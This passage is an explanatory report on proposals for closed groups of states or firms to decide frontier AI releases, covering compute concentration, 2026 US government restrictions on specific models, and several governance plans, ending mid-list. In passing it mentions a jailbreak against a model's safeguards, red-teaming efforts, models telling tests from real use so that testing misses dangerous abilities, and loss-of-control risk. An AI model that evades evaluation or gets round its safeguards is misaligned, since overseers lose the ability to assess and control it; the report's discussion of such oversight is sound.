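# Closed groups deciding on the release of frontier AI, and how excluded states would respond

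## What would it mean for a closed group to decide on AI releases?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The release decision, made after a company finishes training such a model, determines whether anyone outside the company can use it, and if so who, when and with what safeguards. Companies have mostly made this decision alone, but governments now take part too, most visibly in 2026, when the United States cut foreigners off from two leading models. Several proposals would give the decision to a small standing group of states, firms or both. Such a group is closed if its existing members control who joins and they deliberate largely in private. An excluded state is one that is affected by the group's decisions but has no vote in it.

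### From finished model to release

Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, so the release decision is about who may have the file and who may only send requests to a computer that has it.

Before that choice, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by eighteen specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, recommends assessing marginal risk, meaning how much more harm someone could do with the model than with search engines and other existing tools. This is often unclear. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models in 2025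 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous ability.

The developer can then add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, watching accounts for misuse and checking who its customers are. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a diplomacy forum on AI safety, writes that nine of the twelve leading companies name thresholds at which a model requires extra caution. Each company sets its own thresholds, and there is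 no common benchmark.

Someone then decides whether and how to release the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For a frontier model, the main options are no release; restricted release to selected users, organisations or countries; general paid access; and open weights, which means publishing the model's weights file. These options differ most in whether anyone can reverse the decision.

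A developer that keeps a model in-house forgoes revenue and whatever good the model would have done in the meantime, but it can still release the model later. Under restricted release and paid access, the model normally runs on the developer's own servers, and customers send it requests over the internet without ever having the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests starting with a small, selected group of businesses, since the provider can then update or shut down every instance with little disruption if a problem turns up. The provider can shut down a generally available model in the same way, but more people depend on it by then. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what customers have already done with it, such as finding a security hole.

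A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public. Bateman and colleagues warn that harm from an open-weight model can be irrevocable, and that current technology makes such a model extremely difficult, if not impossible, to monitor or restrict. Bad actors can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) separates models whose weights anyone may download from fully open ones, where the developer also publishes the source code and training data, but neither kind can be recalled. A restricted release can also become impossible to recall if the developer gives its chosen partners a copy of the weights instead of access to a server. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that one reason many developers prefer hosted services is that a model is difficult to control after release.

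A body that decides on releases holds two different powers. If it delays or narrows access to a hosted model, it can correct a mistake later, but it cannot recall open weights once they are released. A provider that can cut off an abusive customer's access to a hosted model can also cut off a whole country.

### Five lines along which a body can be closed

Private decisions about release are not new. Bateman and colleagues observed in 2024 that a fairly small number of for-profit companies, most of them Western, had made most of the release decisions for highly capable models by internally weighing factors such as commercial incentives and emerging norms. Academic schemes for graded release tend to assume that companies will keep making these decisions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes these schemes for treating release as a developer's decision about its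 own interface, and proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead. But a body outside the company can also be closed, in at least five ways.

A closed group that decides on AI releases must settle who its members are and whether outsiders can join by meeting a published standard or only by invitation. If its decisions must be unanimous, a single member can block a release when models need the group's approval, or let one go ahead by refusing to object when releases are allowed by default. The group could publish nothing, only its decisions, or also its reasons and test results so that outsiders can check them. It must also define which models it covers, whether by capability, training compute or country of origin. If it covers only its members' models, its decisions won't apply to anyone else's. Those decisions could be binding, with penalties for violations, or only advisory.

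The table places four kinds of decision-maker on these lines. The entries describe the usual or most likely form of each, and real cases vary.

| | Members | Vote | Publishes | Models covered | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's safety committee | Staff and directors whom the firm picks | Advises; management decides | A safety framework, some test results | The firm's own | Company policy, which the firm can rewrite |
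| A national licensing office | Officials of one government | An official or minister decides under the rules | The rules; single licences mostly stay private | Models within its jurisdiction, including exports | Law, with penalties |
| An alliance | Governments that existing members invite | Usually consensus | Communiqués, shared standards | Models from members' developers | A political promise until each member puts it into law |
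| A two-power pact | Two governments | Both must agree | The text, or a summary | Whatever the two name | A promise between rivals |

The firm's committee is the weakest of the four. Miailhe complains that companies move their own thresholds as the race intensifies, and no outsider can stop them.

A licensing office has legal authority, which can extend far beyond its own country. The American export rule of January 2025 covered model weights as well as chips, though with broad exemptions for the weights. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware, noted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the rule classified every country. Other countries had no vote on their classification or on Washington's later decision to rescind the rule.

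The nearest examples of alliances come from related fields. Britain now manages a network of AI safety institutes through which Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore cooperate on testing, but the network does not license anything. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) see a narrow window for democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

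The two-power pact has a small precedent. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. That agreement covers only one use of AI and does not cover releases. A pact on releases would have to be far more demanding, because each side would want proof that the other was not secretly training or using a stronger model. Miailhe therefore includes verification, meaning checks on whether a state or firm keeps its agreements, among the mechanisms that a slowdown should give time to build.

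A group's size is separate from how closed it is. A group of forty states that meets in secret and admits nobody is very closed, more so than a moderately closed group of five that publishes its reasons and admits anyone who meets its standard.

### Why so few could hold this power

A group can hold back only what its members control. A few states and firms control compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

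Frontier training needs a great deal of compute, much of it in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers 500 large AI systems from 2019 to 2025. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus data centre, had 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. The hardware cost of the leading system had roughly doubled every year. If that continued, the leading system in 2030 would cost $200 billion. Few governments could pay this, and they were already falling behind companies, whose share of the compute in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

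Press articles often give the United States 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Miailhe's article of September 2026 does so without citing a source. The first two figures come from Pilz and colleagues, who published them in April 2025 for the situation in March of that year. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the dataset, gave the same shares for May 2025. These are shares of a sample that Pilz and colleagues estimate covers 10–20% of world capacity, although they believe the split between countries is broadly representative. The origin of the EU's 5% is less clear. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* and a chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which both draw on Epoch, give "under 5%", so the round figure is probably an upper limit repeated without the word "under".

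A newer estimate, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, tracks chips through customs records instead of counting known data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60–63% of new compute a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker. The old figure of 75% for the United States therefore still looks about right, while the 15% for China now looks high.

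China's share is the least certain of these numbers. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on known Chinese systems as a lower bound because little about the country's computing infrastructure is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips might make up roughly a third of China's compute, but the range around that figure is very wide. Still, no plausible correction would make China the leader or bring a third country level with the top two. The gap also shows in individual sites, as Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

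Location only partly determines who controls computers, since customers can rent them in another country. The Chinese company ByteDance uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by NDTV. Ownership is as concentrated as location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the US government can reach most of the world's capacity by giving orders to a handful of companies. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, drawing on an Oxford University study, counts 87 AI computing hubs under American companies, 39 under Chinese ones and six under European ones.

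A closed group could therefore be small and still matter. The United States alone could delay most frontier releases. Together with China, it would cover about 82% of compute on Epoch's newer estimate, or 90% on the figure GZERO Media gives, and no third state could block releases on a similar scale. Controlling compute gives a group much less control over a model whose weights are already public, and any group can hold back a capability at most until open models match it.

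### Authority and reaction

Two questions run through the debate about closed bodies, and people often answer one while believing that they have answered the other.

Whether a closed group should have authority over releases at all is a question about values and how institutions ought to work. Solaiman describes the underlying tension as one between concentrating power and mitigating risks. A group that can keep a dangerous model from criminals can also keep a useful one from everybody else. How excluded states would respond is a separate question, which can be forecast from their options, interests and past behaviour without approving of any of it. These states might fiercely resist a group with a good claim to authority, yet not resist one with no claim because they are too weak or too dependent on access to object.

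An argument that a closed group deserves authority because it makes the world safer depends on a forecast of what the excluded states will do. Suppose a group withholds a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, so that few people have that ability for a year or so while defenders repair their systems. If the excluded states go along with this, perhaps in return for help with their own defences, defenders get that time. If they instead pay for a rival model and publish its weights, the ability spreads anyway and cannot be recalled, and the group loses any say it might have had over the rival's safeguards. The group's members could have reasoned equally well in both cases.

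## Who decides on frontier releases today?

At the start of 2026, American companies decided for themselves who could use their most capable models. By the end of July, the US government had forced one company to switch off two models and had asked another to delay a general launch. According to people familiar with its plans, the government also wanted to approve the early customers. Congress had passed no law for this purpose.

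### The companies' own lists

In April, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Because attackers as well as defenders can use that ability, Anthropic gave the model only to a handful of partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the two companies chose the members themselves and often included major enterprise customers. Those customers may well run the systems that most need repair, but the companies also have a commercial reason to pick them. In mid-June, no European bank had Mythos, although experts feared it could speed up attacks on banks in particular, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *G7 leaders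 discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*.

At this stage the government mainly tested models. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on national-security testing (cited in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, 2026). A testing agreement lets officials examine a model without giving them a say in its release.

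Some officials wanted more, and spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a drug before anyone can sell it in the United States. But both the draft order that the White House shelved in May and the version that President Trump signed in June explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

### The order of 2 June

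The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, uses a classified set of tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate". The tests measure only a model's cyber capabilities, so its ability to help novices build biological weapons doesn't affect the designation.

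A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The stated purpose of this early access is to secure critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long the public waits after that.

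The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This promise applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. A third clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't sue the government for breaking the promise.

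### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the government used one of those other powers. Anthropic had just launched two models. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 was available only to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the government ordered the company by letter to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

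The rule reached so far because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A company that serves the public would therefore need to know each user's nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks, and called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

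Anthropic's statement cites "national security authorities" but names no statute. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the ordinary export controls on civilian technology with military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the wording of its later letter suggests that the directive was based on these controls. The controls are an awkward fit for a hosted model. No weights changed hands, so the directive in effect treated use of the model as an export.

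The letter gave no details, so the public knows the government's reasons mainly through Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and in the demonstration the company reviewed, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

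Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a method that worked across a wide range of dangerous requests. It conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, since no company can make a model fully resistant. But it argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. This argument holds whether or not Anthropic played down this particular jailbreak, because every model on the market has similar weaknesses. It doesn't rule out that officials knew of something worse and kept it secret.

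The ban ended on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model or to let foreigners in the United States use it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* also dates the ban from 12 June to 30 June. The legal ban lasted 18 days for both models, not the "couple of months" given in some accounts. The letter allowed Fable 5 to return to general release. Mythos 5 had been open only to Glasswing partners, so the end of the ban did not by itself open it to anyone else. While the ban was in force, leaders at the G7 summit discussed exempting chosen countries or companies.

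### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's two models were still unavailable. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, after a delay of about twelve days, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the Center for American Progress, quotes all three statements.

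In April, Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, so it is unclear whether officials could remove any of them. In mid-July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and other organisations got access to the newest models. One person said that future launches to selected partners would need explicit government approval of each partner. The sources were anonymous and the White House disputed their account, so it is less certain than the events of June.

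The same report linked this power to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration launched with industry in the week of 13 July. The June order had called for a clearinghouse only to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches. According to CNBC's source, however, Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. Under a separate clause of the order, developers and officials choose trusted partners together. If the source is right, the government gave a software repair service control over access to models, and took over a choice that the order had described as joint.

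The resulting US trusted partner programme gives selected organisations advanced models before general release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps among the most sought-after in corporate America, and reports confusion about the programme outside the administration. Early access is very valuable to a bank or software company that wants to find its own flaws before attackers do, and also useful to a company that only wants to get ahead of its competitors. Without published criteria, applicants can't tell which of these reasons counts, or whether political loyalty does. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly admits the Republican National Committee and rejects its Democratic counterpart before an election.

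### A rulebook that few people have read

The agencies finished the framework on time. An official confirmed this on 3 August but did not say what the framework contained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. The administration said it did not plan to publish the text.

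Outsiders know about the framework through people who were briefed or who spoke to participants. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. A developer may hand over such a model, as close to launch-ready as possible, for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access. Axios reported that the developer's own employees would have limited access too. This restriction would close a gap in many earlier proposals, which ignored what a company does with a model before release, but it would also let a review slow the developer's research.

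The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This is odd if its purpose is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, since these models can't be recalled once released. The review therefore also doesn't cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which, according to CNBC, largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if the United States bogs itself down. By contrast, some American makers of open models told Nolan they worry that customers may prefer a closed model that the government has approved.

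Deciding what to review is difficult even for closed models. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended in May that the government review developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and on how much compute it can use. A model that an office approves in one setting may be able to do more in another.

Groups on the left and right pressed the government to publish the framework. Twenty-eight organisations, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) on 9 September. They accepted that the government might withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted it to disclose the standards, the requirements and the structure of the process. They also warned that showing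 the text only to the largest companies could help those companies shape the rules in their own favour. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for disclosure of the framework and the legal authority behind it. The text was still secret a day after the letter, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

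### The accord of 29 September

The next agreement was public and one page long. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists what each company promised:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
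- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and doesn't say who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. It gives nobody outside a company a vote on a release. If the companies keep their promises, it strengthens the weakest of the deciders, the firm's own committee, by adding an auditor and a board that must be told bad news. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could become a closed group, although the accord gives their meetings no power over releases.

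On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, which gives it until about the start of February 2027 if the period began that day. Its members include the vice president and the defence secretary. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Clayton said on 17 October that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Requiring companies to report incidents would give the government much less power than a right to block releases.

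Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January. None of these milestones concerns permission to release a model.

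### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that Trump has taken control of releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and that Congress never explicitly authorised this. But a White House official told CNBC in July that the White House approves no releases and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

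A licence is permission that the law requires before someone may act, with a penalty for acting without it. By that definition, the White House is right that the framework isn't licensing, at least as the order describes it, because a developer can decline the review and release its model anyway.

It is wrong about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government wrote on 30 June that a licence was no longer required, which implies that it had required one until then. Anthropic did not decide the timing or scope of that suspension. But the think tank's point about Congress is weakest here, because export control rests on a statute. Whether Congress meant that statute to cover a chatbot's public users is an open question. Conner also calls the directive a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to license. The directive contradicts the spirit of that promise, but the promise's wording did not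 restrict export controls.

The GPT-5.6 release is better evidence for the think tank's claim. No known legal order held the model back, yet OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and launched broadly after officials agreed. Given Altman's complaint, the company probably would not have chosen this by itself. Conner thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it, and OpenAI may also have wanted the government's goodwill for other reasons, such as its defence contract.

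The dispute doesn't simply follow party lines. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He objects to the burden on companies, while Conner fears that a president could punish enemies and reward friends. Anthropic, which the government had shut down, said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts. Conner also wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency instead of the national-security apparatus.

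The evidence suggests that the review is voluntary in law but that companies have good reason to treat it as compulsory. Two episodes in one month are little evidence of what would happen to a company that declined. If the reports are accurate, though, the arrangement is in some ways harder on companies than a licence would be. Applicants for an ordinary licence can read the rules and know what they must show, whereas here the tests are classified, the framework is secret and the key terms are vague. Foreign governments know even less about the rules than the American companies do, although their citizens' access to a model can depend on them.

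### European and Chinese powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had explicit legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before launch, so in most cases the Commission would act after a model is on sale. The rules are public, and a provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

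China checks earlier, and in practice companies register a public chatbot before they launch it. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures are largely about content, such as material the state considers subversive, and less about whether a model can break into computer networks. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and, as worded, don't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights for users abroad.

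Both powers mainly protect a home market. The American directive instead took models away from people in other countries. European law provides no remedy for that, because the Commission can order an American company to withdraw a model from Europe but not to offer one there.

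## Which closed bodies have been proposed, and who would sit on them?

Six proposals would either replace the American arrangements of 2026, which were not designed to last, with something more permanent or build an international structure around them. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each put one forward in June or July 2026, and researchers wrote the other three in 2024 and 2025. Most are vaguest about what matters most to an excluded state, such as who votes and how new members join.

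### A gatekeeper in one country

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes government approval for frontier models, similar to what aircraft need before they may carry passengers. He published the essay in June 2026, after the executive order of 2 June, which he welcomes as a small step. An outside tester would examine every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the release, or reverse it if the model was already out.

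This would be a real veto, going further than the voluntary, cyber-only review under the June order. It would be narrower than the export controls that officials used against Fable 5, since the government could act only on the four named risks. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions but doesn't specify them in the essay. Foreign governments would have no part in the decision, even though a block on an American model would normally keep it from their citizens too.

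Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different American gatekeeper in July. His plan, quoted in ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, is for a standards body under federal oversight. He points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. The new body would write the tests, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on those that concern national security. Benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models, so start-ups and universities with weaker models could ignore the system.

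At first, developers would share a new model with the body 30 days before release. The body would also encourage them to vet key staff, publish technical details and fund safety research. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, which would give the body a veto there. A model that failed could still be sold in Europe or Asia unless the US government also restricted exports, as it did with Fable 5.

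According to ITPro, foreign companies have little reason to submit to an American test, since Hassabis offers them no inducement except access to the American market. He hopes the body will be a starting point for shared international standards. But the plan as quoted gives foreign governments no vote on the tests and does not specify who would sit on the body's board.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would leave the release decision with the company. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, so he wants the government to authorise several private bodies that compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A developer could choose to join one. If the body certified that the developer took more care than the law would otherwise demand, the developer would be protected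 from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing its models. Ball would regulate firms instead of individual models, so a certifier could also examine models a company uses only internally.

A developer without a certificate could still release any model, but it would risk being held responsible in court for its users' crimes. If courts rarely held developers responsible, companies would have little reason to get certified. Developers could also choose the most lenient certifier, so Ball proposes safeguards meant to prevent a "race to the bottom". Amodei's plan allows for the same kind of private tester, but no developer could opt out of testing and the government could act on the results.

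Under Ball's plan, a private certifier could be as secretive as it liked, but it would have no monopoly, because the government could authorise as many rivals as it wanted. This makes the plan the least closed of the three national ones for companies. It does nothing to include foreign states, because the government that passes the law also chooses and oversees the certifiers.

### A club of democracies

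Amodei combines his national regulator with an international coalition. It would start with democracies that share similar values, then admit less closely aligned countries willing to meet its standards. Members would share chips and the machines for making them, align their safety rules and defend each other against AI-enabled attacks. They would also have to reject the use of AI for mass repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

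The essay contains no voting rule. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which rules out a joint vote on releases. Most of the coalition's frontier developers would be American, so the American regulator would decide whether to release most of the coalition's frontier models. The other members would get chips and compatible rules. They could keep a model out of their own markets, but they couldn't make the United States release one.

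Outsiders would lose access to the supply chain, and the coalition would deliberately make staying out less and less attractive. It is unclear how many countries this would affect, because in one passage of the essay the coalition would deny chips to all outsiders, and in another only to adversaries. The difference doesn't matter for China, but it could determine whether a country such as Vietnam, which might be neither a member nor an adversary, could still build a large data centre. The essay also doesn't specify who would judge whether an applicant meets the standards. If the existing members do, the coalition is a closed body.

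Amodei presented a version of this plan to G7 leaders at a closed lunch during their June summit. According to a CNBC report cited by The Indian Express, he suggested cooperation on structured access to frontier models and a chip trade that excludes China.

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for much less at the same lunch. He proposed an international forum that would set testing standards, provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. OpenAI's summary of his remarks, as quoted by The Indian Express, mentions no members, no voting rule and no power to stop a release. Altman said that democratic governments should decide how to govern AI, but he also wanted "globally accepted standards", which would be hard to get from a group of democracies alone. The forum's membership could end up small or nearly universal.

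Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said other leaders at the lunch also accepted a leading American role in setting standards. OpenAI is one of the companies that proposed the idea, so his account is weak evidence of what those governments would sign.

The most developed plan for an alliance dates from September 2024. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described four institutions that would reinforce each other. National regulators would test frontier models and could eventually refuse to authorise their release. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write common safeguards and check that countries and companies followed them. A chip agreement would reward countries that complied. Finally, the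 United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, models the chip agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not accept inspections. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed to meet the agency's safeguards. A state that later complied could buy them again. He thinks only a few chip-producing places would need to take part actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, has between six and 59 manufacturers. Stockpiling would not help an excluded state for long, because chips go out of date within a few years.

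The joint training project Belfield describes would include the United States, countries such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and companies such as Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He considers three decision rules used elsewhere: unanimity, a simple majority, and votes weighted by financial contribution. Each could produce deadlock or let the others outvote the United States. He therefore expects the American government to make the decisions itself and to notify or consult its partners. His model is the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which allies paid at one of three levels and got access to technology according to their level.

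The partners would still have some influence, because they could complain or leave. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips, so an American project without them would be slower. Belfield considers a rival allied project without the United States, but doubts it is credible, since Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China.

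The project would control releases through the supply of chips, without a law against private training. If a pilot succeeded, manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the project first, and perhaps to nobody else. Companies outside it could then only train weaker models or adapt the project's own. Whoever ran the project would decide on the release of almost every frontier model in the alliance. Either users in partner countries would reach these models through a central server, or a licensed organisation in each country would receive a copy of the weights. The second option would give partners more independence, but Belfield wants inspectors to watch for copying of the weights.

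Belfield compares the allied project with a purely private and a purely American one. In his judgement, it ranks first on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. The high ranking for legitimacy is based on the participation of several democratic governments, which is hard to reconcile with his expectation that only one of them would have a vote.

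China would stay out of the project because of the risk of espionage, and probably out of the agency as well. Edited test results, or monitoring arrangements like those of nuclear arms control, could still reassure China that the project was not preparing an attack. Other outsiders would have a clearer path than in Amodei's coalition, because the agency would certify them against written safeguards. But certification would only entitle them to buy chips, not to join the project, whose participants would agree on membership among themselves. Belfield leaves it to further research to determine what poorer countries could bargain for.

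### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead give China a central role in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that an AI far more capable than humans would probably wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present methods. They want to halt progress towards such a system, possibly for decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would likely catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that the treaty must include both countries and restrain AI development everywhere else.

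An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to agree to any new decision. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and inspects training, and either country could veto that body's decisions. Other states that joined the treaty could attend and speak at some council meetings, but only if the council invited them, and they could not vote.

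The main controls fall on training, so most dangerous models would never reach a release decision. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
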